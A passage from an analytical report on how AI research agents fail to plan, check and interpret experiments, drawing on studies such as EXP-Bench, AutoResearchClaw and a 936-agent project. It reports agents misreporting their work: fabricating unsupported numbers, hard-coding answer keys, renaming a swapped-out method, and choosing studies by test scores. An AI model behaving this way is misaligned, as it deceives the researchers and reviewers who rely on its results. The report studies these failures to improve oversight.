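*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, sorts their failures by stage. An agent can leave out an important control, drift to a different question, run too few samples, or do everything else correctly but misread the data. The first three failures damage the explanation in different ways before the agent starts writing it, while misreading the data is a failure of the explanation itself.

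| Fault in the plan | In the question-answering example | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted experiment | Nobody tests the method without its checking step | It cannot show which step helps, so it leaves a gap or guesses |
| Irrelevant experiment | The team visualises the language model's internal activity | It contains true statements that have no bearing on the claim |
| Invalid experiment | The old method runs on last year's language model | It gives a false cause, and accurate numbers seem to support it |

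Omissions are the easiest of these faults to notice from the explanation, at least for a reader who knows the claim and wonders how it was checked. Invalid experiments are the most dangerous because the explanation looks complete. A reader has to check the plan or the code to learn that the two methods ran on different models.

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, give unusually clear evidence about omissions. They built simulated organisms with 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. In each, one gene or signal was stuck in the wrong state. Agents could raise, lower or block genes and switch on signals, usually with a budget of about 30 experiments. They had to name the fault before they could test a cure. The researchers invented all the names, so the agents could not rely on what they knew about biology.

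Seven models each worked on 60 organisms. In 108 of the 420 sessions, the agent never altered the faulty component, and in none of these did it name the right fault. Agents that altered it in only one direction were right 4% of the time, compared with 71% for those that tried both. The last comparison is partly circular, since an agent that already suspects the right gene will test it more thoroughly. But an agent that never altered the faulty component could in principle have worked out the fault from experiments on other genes, and none did.

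A wrong explanation can go unnoticed if the practical result is good. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both restored healthy traits in all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus named the correct fault in only 55% of cases and Sonnet in 35%. Changing a gene can compensate for a fault even if that gene didn't cause it. Similarly, the question-answering team could have a method that works but credit the wrong step. That might not matter to people who use the whole method, but another team that copied only that step wouldn't get the same benefit.

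Irrelevant experiments can mislead models, which tend to find meaning in the results. Gogleva and colleagues showed the models 43 results for which two possible faults predicted almost the same measurement. The models correctly answered that the result could not distinguish between the faults only 30% to 53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually picked the fault whose prediction was slightly closer. When the models already had a working hypothesis, they abandoned it because of such a result in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases. An underpowered experiment produces the same kind of uninformative result, so a model that explains it is likely to read too much into it.

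The simulator always returned correct measurements, so this study does not cover invalid experiments. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closer to doing so in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*. They turned 620 science problems into tasks of 3 to 13 steps and inserted faults such as a false premise, altered data or a misleading method. Eight models attempted each problem with and without the fault.

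The models often continued with the bad information without detecting it. Some faults had no visible effect for several steps, then caused an error when the model reused the information. Once an error had spread beyond the step where it appeared, it was more likely to persist than to disappear. Models that did better on the clean problems sometimes lost more accuracy, though their accuracy was also higher to begin with. The problems come from existing tests with known answers, so they are tidier than research problems, which have no answer key.

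A single wrong input can have a large effect. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports an experiment that changed one argument in an agent's tool call. Agents answered 516 tasks correctly without the change, but got 286 of those (55%) wrong with it. Another 47 tasks went from wrong to right, so some of these switches were probably due to chance. Among runs in which every call passed an automatic validity check, 67% of correct answers became wrong. This higher figure fits the idea that errors do more harm when nothing flags them, though runs that pass the check may also differ in other ways.

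Mistakes in interpreting good evidence may be easier to correct than errors of fact. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) reports that scientific agents repaired 33 of 68 errors in which they had found the right evidence but failed to connect it to the answer, and 13 of 36 errors of fact. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance, but one would expect it, because rereading the data can correct a misreading but not an error in the data.

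### Explaining another agent's experiments

Gogleva and colleagues also ran a comparison that comes close to measuring how much errors in a plan harm the explanation. They gave all seven models one complete record of experiments for each of 43 organisms and asked them to name the fault. Of these records, 42 came from sessions by Opus 4.6. The table compares these answers with how each model did on the same organisms when it had to choose its own experiments.

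| Model | Correct from its own experiments | Correct from the supplied records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 58% | 0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 47% | 3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 49% | 21 points |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 37% | 28 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 12% | 42% | 30 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16% | 51% | 35 points |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26% | 77% | 51 points |

Five of the seven models improved by more than 20 points when they explained better experiments than the ones they had chosen. With 43 organisms, each percentage has a margin of error of around 10 to 14 points, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern is too strong to be due to chance. For weaker planners, much of what looks like poor explanation seems to come from choosing poor experiments.

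Opus 4.6 also missed useful experiments, so the harm from poor planning could be greater when measured against an ideal plan than against these records. In addition, the comparison gave each model a clean log to read and one question to answer, whereas in the live sessions it had to manage a long series of tool calls. This change made no difference to Opus 4.6, which was mostly reading its own records, but it may have helped the other models.

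Qwen 3.5 did better than Opus 4.6 on Opus's own records, but it was right only 53% of the time when Gogleva and colleagues narrowed the choice to two possible faults, which should have been easier. Qwen's 51-point gain therefore deserves less confidence than the others.

Even with a good set of experiments, most models were wrong about half the time. Gogleva and colleagues traced much of this to the models' difficulty in working out what each possible fault predicted. When the models had to choose between two faults, they were right 51% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they were also told what each fault predicted for every experiment in the record, they were right 88% to 100% of the time, which showed that they could find the decisive result and interpret it.

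A plan could therefore help by stating in advance what each hypothesis predicts for each experiment, as the verdict line does in the six-line plan for the question-answering study. Whoever interprets the results would then have less to work out. In the test, however, the predictions came from the simulator and were correct, whereas a planner's predictions may be wrong.

A thorough set of experiments does not guarantee a good explanation either. Gogleva and colleagues wrote a conventional program that blocked and boosted every gene in turn. It predicted the effects of new combinations with 93% accuracy but named the correct fault only 10% of the time. Giving a model an oracle plan therefore removes one source of error but leaves others.

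### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

All these measurements depend on what counts as a good explanation. Human graders may favor fluent writing, and similarity scores favor wording close to the experts'. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether an explanation helps a second model predict new results. The first model, the scientist, runs up to ten experiments in a simulated setting and writes a short explanation of what it has learned. The second, the novice, sees only that explanation. If the explanation is good, the novice should predict almost as well as the scientist.

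The table shows four of the ten settings, with GPT-4o in both roles. Lower errors are better, and an error of 0 means the predictions were no better than always guessing the average.

| Setting | Scientist before any experiments | Scientist after ten experiments | Novice with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a falcon population over time | 1.95 | −0.57 | −0.65 |
| Numbers of predators and prey | 0.38 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
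| Students' answers to exam questions | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0.12 |
| Survival after a mastectomy | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

For the falcons, the explanation conveyed everything the novice needed. For predators and prey, the scientist had learned something useful, but most of it was lost in the explanation. The survival results are the most worrying, because the scientist's predictions got worse after ten experiments and the novice's were worse still. Each survival experiment shows only whether one patient is alive, so ten are a very small sample, and GPT-4o may have drawn too strong a conclusion from them. All of these scores are averages of five runs, and the novice's survival score in particular varied a lot.

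Gandhi and colleagues also saw models hold on to early assumptions. In one setting, a model had to predict the strength of a signal from hidden sources. It assumed that the signal faded evenly in all directions from the centre of the map and kept this assumption after further experiments. Models often predicted better when the instructions hid what the setting was about, perhaps because they then had fewer preconceptions.

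Qwen2.5-32B chose less informative experiments than GPT-4o but still predicted well in some settings. If almost any ten observations reveal the pattern, as may be true of a steadily growing population, choosing them badly does little harm. The effect of a bad plan on the explanation probably varies a great deal from one subject to another, which is a reason not to apply a single figure to science as a whole.

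BoxingGym could be used to measure how much a model's choice of experiments worsens its explanation. One copy of a model would explain the results of ten experiments it had chosen, and another copy would explain the results of ten chosen to maximise expected information gain. Novice models would then make predictions from each explanation, and the difference in their errors would measure the effect. Most runs take only two or three minutes, and the models Gandhi and colleagues tested are old enough to need replacing anyway. The main limitation is that BoxingGym fixes the type of experiment in each setting, so a model can choose an uninformative question but cannot forget a control or compare two systems unfairly. The test would therefore miss some of the most serious planning errors.

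### Building on earlier mistakes

A model that explains its own plan is also at a disadvantage because the plan's mistakes are already in the text it is continuing. Language models learn to write text that fits what came before, and justifying a mistake fits better than retracting it.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 made false claims to support wrong answers they had already given. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions, which the models usually answered before giving any reasons. GPT-4 said, for example, that 9,677 is not a prime number and then supported this by claiming that it equals 13 × 745. When shown their own false claims in a new session, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so the models had the knowledge to avoid most of these claims.

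Zhang and colleagues chose questions that the models would find hard to answer immediately, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the errors. Current models usually reason first, so the original demonstration is mainly of historical interest. But a research plan is also an early commitment, and careful reasoning about an experiment's results won't help if it assumes the plan was right.

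In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's past mistakes make it more likely to make new ones. They used a simple task that required no planning because the model was, in effect, given the correct plan. The model received a list of words, each with a number, and at every turn it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total.

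Even with a constant error rate, long tasks are hard. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects itself, its chance of completing $H$ steps without a mistake falls to one half at

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. But Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate was not constant. They edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the conversation contained, the less accurate the next step was, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long conversations better but were still vulnerable to it.

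Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were an exception, as their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier conversation also helped models that did not reason first, while telling a model to check its own answers helped only partly. The test was artificial, but it suggests that newer models are less likely to make further mistakes just because they have already made some.

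Working carefully after an error does not remove it from the result. If a total is seven too high at turn 10 and the model adds every later number correctly, the total will still be seven too high at turn 100. The model can fix this by starting again from the list of words, which still has all the information it needs. A model that explains an experiment can likewise recalculate the scores from the raw data and catch a mistake in the analysis. But it can't recover answers to 1,150 questions that nobody asked, or the result of an ablation that nobody ran, so it can at best say that they are missing.

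Agents recover from some mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 57% of later errors. The figure was 76% if the later error was of the same type and 48% if it was not. Agents may learn from the first recovery, or some tasks may just contain errors that are easy to fix. Correcting an error did not guarantee that the agent finished the task, since others could remain. Recovery is even harder when the error is in the plan, because no error message appears when a program tests 100 questions instead of 1,250.

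## Whether checks stop errors during a complete research run

Several checks can catch mistakes during a complete research run. Faulty programs crash, agents review one another's work, and some systems compare every number in the paper with the files that produced it. These checks now catch many errors in code and reporting, but far fewer in experimental design, because an unfair comparison gives the same numbers every time someone runs it.

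### Stage scores in EXP-Bench

EXP-Bench gave agents 461 tasks from 51 papers and scored each stage of the experiment separately. The table shows the two agents that Kon and colleagues ranked highest in May 2025.

| Measure | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Design: share of criteria met | 18.4% | 16.0% |
| Implementation: share of required parts present | 20.3% | 35.0% |
| Execution: programs that ran | 15.0% | 33.2% |
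| Conclusion: correct answers | 21.0% | 13.4% |
| Design, implementation and conclusion all correct | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| All correct, and the program ran | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The last row amounts to about two tasks for o3-mini and one for Claude. Both are early-2025 models and had at most 40 minutes per task, so current agents would surely do better. But the frontier agents in *Into the Unknown* (October 2026) still could not get everything right at once.

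A program may run and still be wrong for the experiment. A third of Claude's programs ran, but only 14.9% both ran and suited the experiment. For Amazon's Nova Pro, 26.8% ran, but none of those were suitable.

Agents also reached correct conclusions without a correct experiment. Of the runs that Kon and colleagues executed across all agents, 3.7% passed an integrity check and had both the right design and the right conclusion, but only 0.4% also had the right implementation. So in roughly nine out of ten of the 3.7%, the agent's code could not properly support its answer. Kon and colleagues noticed that agents often gave plausible answers without running the experiment at all. Checking only the conclusion against the published paper would not have caught this.

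### Why the stage scores can't be multiplied

The design and implementation scores are average shares of criteria met, not success rates. An agent that met half the criteria on every task would score 50% for design without producing one fully correct design. Multiplying the scores therefore doesn't explain the low totals, even though for o3-mini the product (18.4% × 20.3% × 21.0%, or about 0.8%) is not far from the actual 1.4%.

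Real success rates can't simply be multiplied either. The correct formula is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = P(D)\,P(I \mid D)\,P(C \mid D, I)$$

where $D$, $I$ and $C$ stand for a correct design, implementation and conclusion. $P(I \mid D)$ is the success rate for implementation among runs whose design was already correct. It can be much higher than the overall rate, because some tasks are easier than others at every stage.

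Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. An agent gets each of four stages right 90% of the time on easy tasks and 10% of the time on hard ones. It completes 66% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or 33% overall. Its average at every stage is 50%, so multiplying the stage averages would give a completion rate of only $0.5^4 \approx 6\%$.

Corrections also raise the overall success rate. An agent that gets each of four stages right 80% of the time will finish 41% of its runs without an error. If it later finds and repairs half of its mistakes, that share rises to about 66% ($0.9^4$). Testing each stage with a known-correct input gives a closer estimate of the rates in the formula, but it leaves out these later repairs. Measuring whether checks work therefore requires following individual runs from start to finish.

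### Four attempts to write a paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have language models carry out a complete machine learning research project. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro developed the ideas, planned the experiments and evaluated the results. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the programs. Three projects failed. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

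One of the failures shows how a bad baseline can ruin a claim. The project was about world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change so that a controller can plan ahead. The usual training method makes the model reconstruct images pixel by pixel. The agents proposed training it to reproduce what a vision-language model perceives in the image, and they expected this to give better control. The baseline was Dreamer, an established world model. The project then went wrong in several steps:

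1. The plan trained the systems on fixed recordings of random actions. Dreamer has to learn from the results of its own actions.
2. The prompt mentioned modern machine learning practices, so the coding agent rewrote Dreamer in a different programming framework instead of using the original code.
3. The new version received zeros in place of the real rewards. The part of Dreamer that estimates how good a situation is therefore learned nothing.
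4. Another coding mistake stopped the new training signal from reaching the part of the model it was supposed to train.
5. The baseline's performance came out 95% below published results.

The evaluation agent rated the implementation's fidelity as low and concluded that the experiment had not created the conditions for a valid test. The project dropped its original claim about better control. The check worked, since the baseline had learned nothing and almost any method could have beaten it, but it came after the experiment. Correcting the rewards would not have been enough, because the plan would still have trained Dreamer on the wrong kind of data.

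Another project tested a planning method in a small grid world where the player can fall into holes. Both the new method and the baseline avoided nearly every fall, so the test was too easy to show which was better. The agents also used only one random starting point. When training ran too slowly, the coding agent replaced the idea's central search method with a simpler one but kept the original name. The evaluation agent caught both the easy test and the misleading name, again after the run.

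In the successful project, the agents first tried to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its safety rules. They expected a model's answers to such prompts to be inconsistent. The detector did badly, so the revision agent changed the project into a study of why it failed. It wrote seven new hypotheses and tested them, which is better than inventing an explanation for the first result. However, as one reviewer pointed out, the agents had tested a simplified version of the detection method, so the final claim covers only that version.

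People found faulty outputs in the successful project that the evaluation agent had missed, and they ended most of the failed experiments themselves. Trehan and Chopra noticed that the evaluation agents were too optimistic when they relied on the coding agent's reports, and recommended making the evaluators read the raw logs. The projects show that a late check can prevent a false claim without saving the experiment, but four projects are too few to show how common any of these failures are.

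### Faults that the finished paper hides

A reviewer reading the paper might find a fault that nobody caught during the run. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how likely that is. They first looked for four kinds of fault in the later version of The AI Scientist and in Agent Laboratory, another open-source research system. The systems had to work out whether rows of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule. The researchers had invented this task, so the models could not have seen it in training.

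| Fault | Test | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | Pick 4 of 20 datasets with disguised names | Took the first four on the list in 82.4% of its selections | Made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five levels when it saw earlier methods' scores, and 18.0% when it did not |
| Data leakage | Wrong labels limit honest accuracy to about 80% or 70% | Exceeded the limit in 1 of 20 runs | Exceeded it in 5 of 20 runs |
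| Misuse of metrics | Choose between two equally good metrics, one of which looks worse because of planted errors | Choice depended on the order of the list | Often reported both, but sometimes substituted others |
| Selection after the fact | Choose among five candidate studies after the researchers reversed their test scores | Chose the candidate with the worst training results in 10% of trials, up from 1% | Chose it in 49% of trials, up from 0% |

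The two systems got impossibly high scores by using only part of the supplied data or making up new data, and the papers did not always disclose this. The AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy in three runs. Neither system trained on the test data or picked whichever metric made its results look better, though their choices of metric were often arbitrary.

The most serious problem is that both systems used test scores to decide which study to continue or report, although researchers are supposed to hold the test data back until the end. This favours lucky results, especially in The AI Scientist, whose tree search produces many candidates.

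Luo and colleagues then built sets of 200 projects for each fault, half of which contained it. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the fault, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
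| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The paper alone was almost useless, since guessing would score 50%. Adding logs and code helped a great deal, which is good evidence for the recommendation that conferences require them. Some of the improvement, though, may have come from planted faults being easier to spot. Luo and colleagues planted leakage and misuse of metrics by hand because these faults were rare in the systems' own work.

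When given logs and code, the auditor found 78.3% of the faults but also wrongly flagged 30.0% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of the flagged projects would have it ($0.078 / (0.078 + 0.270)$). A conference could use such an auditor to decide which papers people should examine, but it would be unfair to reject papers just because it flagged them. A newer model would probably do better.

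### What each remedy can catch

Developers have tried several ways to stop errors earlier. The table shows how five of them apply to the question-answering study, in which a new method rewrites the question and checks its draft answer.

| Remedy | A fault it can catch | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | The ablation program crashes | The program runs but never turns off the checking step |
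| Linking each number to its output file | The paper reports 75.2% where the file has 72.5% | The old method ran on last year's model, and the file records its score correctly |
| Formal contracts between stages | The plan has no ablation | The plan has an ablation that removes the wrong step |
| Human approval of the plan | The two methods use different language models | The coding agent changes the experiment after approval |
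| Independent replication | A bug in the original code produced the gain | Both teams make the same unfair comparison |

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed comparison in *AutoResearchClaw*. Their system divides research into 23 stages and includes versions of the first four remedies. It ran on GPT-5.3-codex in the main comparison. They removed its main mechanisms one at a time, ran each version three times on the same ten topics, and kept the best result for each topic.

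| Version | Papers completed | Papers scoring at least 5 out of 10 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | 3 | 5.62 |
| Without debate between agents | 10 | 1 | 4.25 |
| Without repair of failed programs | 6 | 1 | 4.83 |
| Without lessons from earlier runs | 9 | 2 | 5.14 |
| Without checking of reported results | 10 | 5 | 5.48 |

Running the code and repairing it automatically mainly helped the system finish, but a repair can change the experiment unnoticed. In the grid-world project, the coding agent responded to a slow program by dropping the idea the program was meant to test. Kong and colleagues also warn that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. The code should therefore be compared with the plan again after each repair.

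### Linking numbers to their sources

AutoResearchClaw keeps a registry of every value its experiments produce. The writing agent can read the registry but can't change it. Once a draft is ready, a program extracts the numbers and looks for each one in the registry under the right experimental condition. It rejects the paper if the abstract or results contain a number it can't match.

Without this check, the number of acceptable papers rose from three to five. But Liu, Qiu and colleagues inspected those five and found that three contained values no experiment had produced, so the scoring had rewarded made-up results. The check's benefit is among the clearest of any remedy, even with only ten topics, because invented numbers are easy to identify from a complete record.

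A much larger project used a similar record. The preprint *A Society of AI Scientists* reports that 936 agents produced 936 studies in twelve weeks. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, dates the preprint to 19 November 2026. People at 35 laboratories supplied the topics, budgets and computers but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

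The conclusions were much less reliable than the numbers. In the project's final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal and collected criticisms of its submissions from AI referees. An editor turned 276 of these criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Readers can confirm a score of 91.7% by following a link to the output file, but they can't tell from the link whether the test measured what the authors said it did.

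In one case, an agent reported 91.7% accuracy in a paper, but answers to the test questions had leaked into the experiment. The agent found the leak when it audited its work after the editor warned about similar problems. Without the leak, accuracy fell to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

The editor had found problems in three other submissions by reading their code, which took 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The third study gave the model the functions it was meant to discover.

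Referees who read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions discussed the weakness. An agent that receives this kind of review has little incentive to repair an experiment. Agents in the shadow evaluations had responded to AI reviews mostly by adding caveats.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's. Two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' studies against human preprints and scored the agents about two points higher out of ten for rigour. However, Maier reports that the overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured replication process. Papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human ones.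 The ratings are also weak evidence of rigour because the raters saw only the text, and in another of the project's tests, all 21 text-only judges failed a basic check that used papers with scrambled words.

### Contracts between stages

A formal contract specifies what one stage must pass to the next. In AutoResearchClaw, for example, the hypothesis stage must produce two to four claims that an experiment could contradict, each with the baselines it needs. Before using computing time, the system also checks whether two ablations contain identical code and whether any program contains a hard-coded result. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a similar approach in which a controller checks the work against written criteria after each stage.

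Contracts are good at catching omissions. For example, a contract could require every plan to include a sample-size calculation, which would then be recomputed automatically. This would catch the experiment with 100 questions instead of 1,250. OptED's checklist for planners works on the same principle.

Neither system's published results isolate the effect of contracts. The AutoResearchClaw comparison did test removing debate, in which one agent proposes ideas, another judges whether they are feasible, and a third looks for weaknesses. Quality fell by 1.37 points, the largest drop from removing any single mechanism. Discussing whether a baseline is fair probably does more good than confirming that the plan has one. But Liu, Qiu and colleagues removed the debate about the plan and the debate about the results at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more.

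Agents that review each other may also miss the same errors. Torres summarises a protein designer's account of using separate agents to coordinate, execute and review the work. The reviewer helped but did not guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions. The same problem appeared among the 936 agents, many of which ran on models from the same families.

### When people should step in

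Human approval takes time, so it matters where people use it. Liu, Qiu and colleagues compared seven arrangements on ten topics, with one run for each. The table shows six of the arrangements. Unfinished and invalid papers count as failures.

| Where people intervened | Valid papers | Papers scoring at least 5 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 8 | 2 |
| Three points before the experiment | 8 | 3 |
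| Three points after the experiment | 6 | 3 |
| All six of those points | 8 | 7 |
| Literature, experimental design and final quality | 10 | 5 |
| Every stage | 10 | 5 |

Early interventions on the literature, hypotheses and design raised the number of acceptable papers only from two to three, so approving the plan was not enough. People made some plans more realistic, for example by cutting one experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, but the agents then drew conclusions that went beyond their results. Later interventions could correct those conclusions but couldn't supply evidence the experiment hadn't collected.

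The combination of early and late advice did best, and Liu, Qiu and colleagues conclude that targeted help beats constant supervision. Targeted help plausibly works, but the case against constant supervision is weaker. People who intervened at every stage also intervened at the six useful points, so their worse results need an explanation. Liu, Qiu and colleagues think routine approvals added noise. The difference could also be luck, since each arrangement had only one run per topic. Even the gap between seven papers and two has a p-value of about 0.07 if the runs are treated as independent.

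These results also depend on the quality of the advice. The human experts in SoundnessBench recognised most unsound plans, but a tired supervisor giving 23 approvals may not. Agents can also produce work faster than people can review it. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to fully review what their agents produced in a few weeks.

### Three levels of replication

Replication can mean rerunning the original code, writing new code from the paper's description, or designing a new test of the same claim. Rerunning the code takes the least work but catches the fewest kinds of error.

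*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes an automated system that reran the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices, although a flagged discrepancy need not affect the main finding. The system also tested whether results changed under different assumptions, which can expose a fragile conclusion even when an exact rerun reproduces it.

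Writing new code catches more errors than rerunning the original code. A second implementation would probably not repeat a mistake such as Dreamer's missing rewards, and the two teams would then notice that their baselines disagreed. Writing new code also exposes details that the original paper left out. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model trained for replication, did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not seen before. An automatic judge scored the attempts against written criteria, and its scores agreed with human assessments. If models this small can replicate papers well, research systems could routinely replicate their own work.

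A faithful replication copies the original design. If a paper compares two question-answering methods that ran on different language models, a second team that follows the paper will get the same misleading gain. To find the error, someone has to question the comparison or design a different test.

### Errors that leave the data correct

The AutoResearchClaw study describes an error that checks against the data could not catch. The system had to compare eight methods for choosing a model when data are scarce. Without human advice, it produced a complete paper in which all eight methods had exactly zero bias. The experiment had produced those zeros, so they passed the registry's check. But identical results could not show which method was better, and the sensible interpretation was that the experiment had not worked. When a human advised it to check that the methods gave different results,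 the system produced a usable but still exploratory comparison.

Errors in the comparison can be even simpler. AI Village's *Research Robots* describes a group of agents, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, that designed a study of human behaviour and recruited 39 participants but forgot to include the experimental condition. The study therefore had nothing to compare, even if every answer in the data was accurate.

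The agents in the 936-agent project also often misinterpreted null results. Of 552 abstracts that reported one, 68% treated it as proof that there was no effect. Rerunning the analysis would not reveal this error, because it would give the same non-significant result each time. A program could catch many of these errors by comparing the confidence interval with the smallest effect that would matter, but only if the plan had stated that effect.

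A program can also check for suspicious results that some bad designs produce, such as eight identical results or a test on which both methods are nearly perfect. A baseline that scores 95% below its published level is almost certainly broken. These checks don't require understanding the research question, and they would have flagged three of the failures described above. Running them on a small pilot would be better still, because the agent could change the design before using the rest of its budget.

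An unfair comparison with plausible numbers is much harder to catch. In the question-answering study, an auditor could see from the logs that the two methods ran on different language models, but would also have to recognise that this made the comparison unfair. *Survey of AI for Research v0* proposes asking whether a paper's claims match the strongest check the system can perform. By that standard, a system that can only trace numbers to files may report that one program scored five points more than another, but not that rewriting and checking caused the gain.

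## What this means for the speed of research

Checks during a run seldom catch a badly designed experiment, so faster execution can produce wrong answers sooner as well as right ones. The speedup in research depends on how quickly agents can run experiments and how many of those experiments can answer the questions they were designed to answer. Most of the recent figures on speed come from AI companies, which use agents to develop their next models.

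### What OpenAI's agents do unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. But the mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate.

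Success also depended on the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

These figures provide little evidence about how well models choose experiments, because a researcher had usually decided what to do before delegating the task. If the question-answering team's plan had specified 100 questions instead of 1,250, an agent that ran all 100 correctly would presumably still count as a success.

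The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's agents into six kinds of work, from deciding what to pursue to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share. This is only limited evidence that the agents do little planning, because OpenAI measured output by the amount of text, and a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out. OpenAI's statement that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue is more informative.

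The researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents may therefore be starting to contribute ideas, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate, and a system can meet it with human help. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's next target is an automated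 AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

An AI classifier judged the outcomes for the September success rates, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Planning tasks may well have been excluded at a higher rate than other tasks, because it is harder to tell whether a plan was good than whether a program works.

OpenAI's researchers are using agents more. The median researcher's daily use, at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although the company had also gained computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest.

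METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, came closer to measuring progress itself. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. Later that month, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

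### From faster runs to valid results

Faster execution may not speed up research by the same factor. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 70 for writing code and running experiments and 30 for everything else, such as planning and interpreting the results. If execution becomes ten times faster, the 70 days shrink to 7 and the project takes 37 days, making it about 2.7 times faster overall. Even if execution were instantaneous, the project would still take 30 days, so the overall speedup would be at most about 3.3 times.

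OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) make the same point about science in general in *Science at the Frontier*.

Now suppose that all the old plans were valid but half of the new ones are not. The team finishes 2.7 projects in 100 days, but only 1.35 of them produce valid results. In general, the gain in valid output is

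$$\text{gain} = \frac{v_{\text{new}} / v_{\text{old}}}{(1-f) + f/k + c}$$

where $f$ is the share of the project spent on execution, $k$ is how many times faster execution becomes, and $v_{\text{new}}$ and $v_{\text{old}}$ are the shares of plans that are valid after and before the change. The last term, $c$, is the extra time people spend checking each project, as a fraction of the project's old length.

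The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, where checking also improves the plans. The team originally finished one project per 100 days.

| Assumptions | Projects per 100 days | Valid results per 100 days |
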